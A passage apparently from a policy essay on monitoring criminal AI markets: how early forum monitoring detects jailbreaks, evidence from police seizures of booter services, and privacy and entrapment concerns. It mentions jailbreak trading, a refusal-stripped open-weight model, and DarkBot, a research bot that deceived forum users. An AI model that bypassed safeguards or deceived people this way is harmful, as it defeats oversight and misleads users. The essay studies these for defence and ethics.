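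Better monitoring would also lengthen this gap, even if sellers behaved as before, because it would find techniques earlier. Some techniques are probably on sale before anyone discusses them publicly, so monitors may first see them in an advertisement.

Providers and forum researchers could work together to better measure how much warning forum monitoring gives. When researchers find a new jailbreak on a forum, the provider could search its records for the first time anyone used it. If the first use came 40 days before the first post, monitoring the forum could not have given an early warning. The provider could publish these delays for many jailbreaks without releasing the prompts or anyone's conversations. The results would show whether collecting more posts was likely to help.

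### How long disruption lasts

Dupont and colleagues want the police to use monitoring to slow the spread of criminal AI. They propose mapping the social networks of the people who develop and promote new uses, so that investigators can focus on the most influential. They also suggest discrediting established sellers, flooding markets with fake products, and planting stories about criminals whose use of AI exposed them.

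They did not test these ideas. The closest evidence comes from police action against booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the largest campaign so far and reviewed earlier ones. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, used internet traffic data to study the December 2018 seizures and also found only a temporary reduction in attacks.

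| Action | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| British search adverts warning that attacks are illegal, December 2017 to June 2018 | attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere rose | about six months, ending soon after the adverts did |
| Seizure of 15 sites, December 2018 | fewer attacks | a few weeks |
| Seizure of 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40 per cent fewer attacks worldwide | at most about six weeks |
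| Seizure of 13 web addresses, May 2023 | little change in attacks | none clearly measured |

More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day, as did all of those seized the following May, typically within two days. But they had 80–90 per cent less traffic, probably because many customers did not know the new addresses. Forum and chat discussions also suggested that the repeated seizures had made users feel less safe, and some operators left the market.

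British police also set up fake booter sites before the first seizures. People who registered received a warning that buying attacks was illegal, and officers visited a few in person. The police revealed the fake sites in March 2023, which gave users a reason to distrust the real ones too. The seizures, warnings and fake sites overlapped, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

Like a booter, a dark AI service needs customers to find its website and trust the people running it. It would therefore probably lose customers after a seizure, even if it returned the next day. A seizure would do much less against a shared prompt or a downloaded model, because people could keep using their copies. There is less evidence about the effects of closing whole forums. When a large hacking forum removed its main booter section in 2016, advertising spread to separate Discord and Telegram channels,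 with no central meeting place.

Six weeks could still be useful if police and the provider worked together, because a well-timed seizure might limit a technique's use while the provider built a new defence. Police already time many booter operations for Christmas, when attacks usually increase. The equivalent moment for AI might be the release of a much more capable model.

The proposal to flood markets with bogus products looks weaker, because sellers already do this. Discrediting dark AI services might also push buyers towards mainstream models, where providers can monitor their use, or towards downloaded models, where providers can't. The police would need to know which was more likely before deciding whether the campaign was worthwhile. Planted stories about arrests face a similar problem, because forum members already warn one another that AI companies cooperate with the police. Nobody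 has measured whether further warnings would change their behaviour.

The evidence for truthful warnings is stronger. The British adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and seemed to work for much longer than the seizures did, although similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. Many booter customers wrongly believed they were doing nothing illegal. A warning that the activity is illegal would work less well on hobbyists who jailbreak chatbots, because that is often legal, but it might deter someone about to make sexual images of a classmate.

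### Privacy, deception and research

Most people whose conversations a provider scans have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 100 of a service's million users are seeking help with a serious crime, and that a detector flags 90 of them and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. About 1,000 of the people it flags, or 92 per cent, will be innocent. Human reviewers can prevent many wrongful bans, but only by reading those people's conversations. Providers should therefore limit what reviewers can see and how long they keep it, and give users a way to appeal.

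Forums also have ordinary users, and many posts concern legal subjects. Researchers protect users' privacy in different ways. Hughes and colleagues left the forums unnamed and reworded quotations. Ricaldi and colleagues used archived pages from which the supplier had removed personal information, and they did not contact anyone. Bossi and colleagues replaced usernames with codes in their data, but they also released links to public threads, where readers could presumably see the original names.

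DarkBot also deceived the people it questioned. The researchers had approval from their university's ethics committee and published a general privacy notice, but did not ask for individual consent, because asking would have defeated the study's purpose. They monitored the live conversations and barred DarkBot from impersonating real people or encouraging crime. Companies that copy the method may have no ethics committee to stop them from dropping those limits.

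Deception by the state can do more damage. Vu and colleagues note that police-run services raise questions about entrapment (leading someone into a crime they would not otherwise have committed) and about interventions that cause the harm they are meant to prevent. A fake site that only displays a warning is easier to justify than a working criminal service that police keep open to gather evidence. False stories about AI companies could also reach ordinary users and discourage them from asking a chatbot about health or legal problems. An AI company that took part in the deception would find it harder to persuade customers that its privacy promises were true.

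Aggressive monitoring may also push people into closed groups. Bossi and colleagues built DarkBot partly because useful discussions were already moving out of public view, and forum members would have another reason to leave if they discovered that some of the others were police or research bots. Fewer people would then learn a technique, but it might go undetected for longer. That trade-off could be acceptable for a jailbreak that helps with routine fraud, but it would be a bad one for a jailbreak that a small group could use to cause a disaster.

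Honest researchers are also at risk. A map of the most influential people in a jailbreaking community will include red-teamers who report what they find, and possibly an undercover analyst. Investigators should therefore look for evidence of harm before acting against someone for being well connected. Rules against altered models could also affect defenders. For example, parts of DarkBot run on an open-weight model with its refusals removed, because an ordinary model might have refused to discuss the attacks it was supposed to investigate.

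Some of the researchers who evaluated the booter seizures had helped the police beforehand by testing and ranking the services. This cooperation gave them unusually good data, including records of visits to the seized sites. But forum members who learn of such cooperation may refuse interviews with academics, which Hughes and colleagues recommend as one of the best ways to fill the gaps in forum data.
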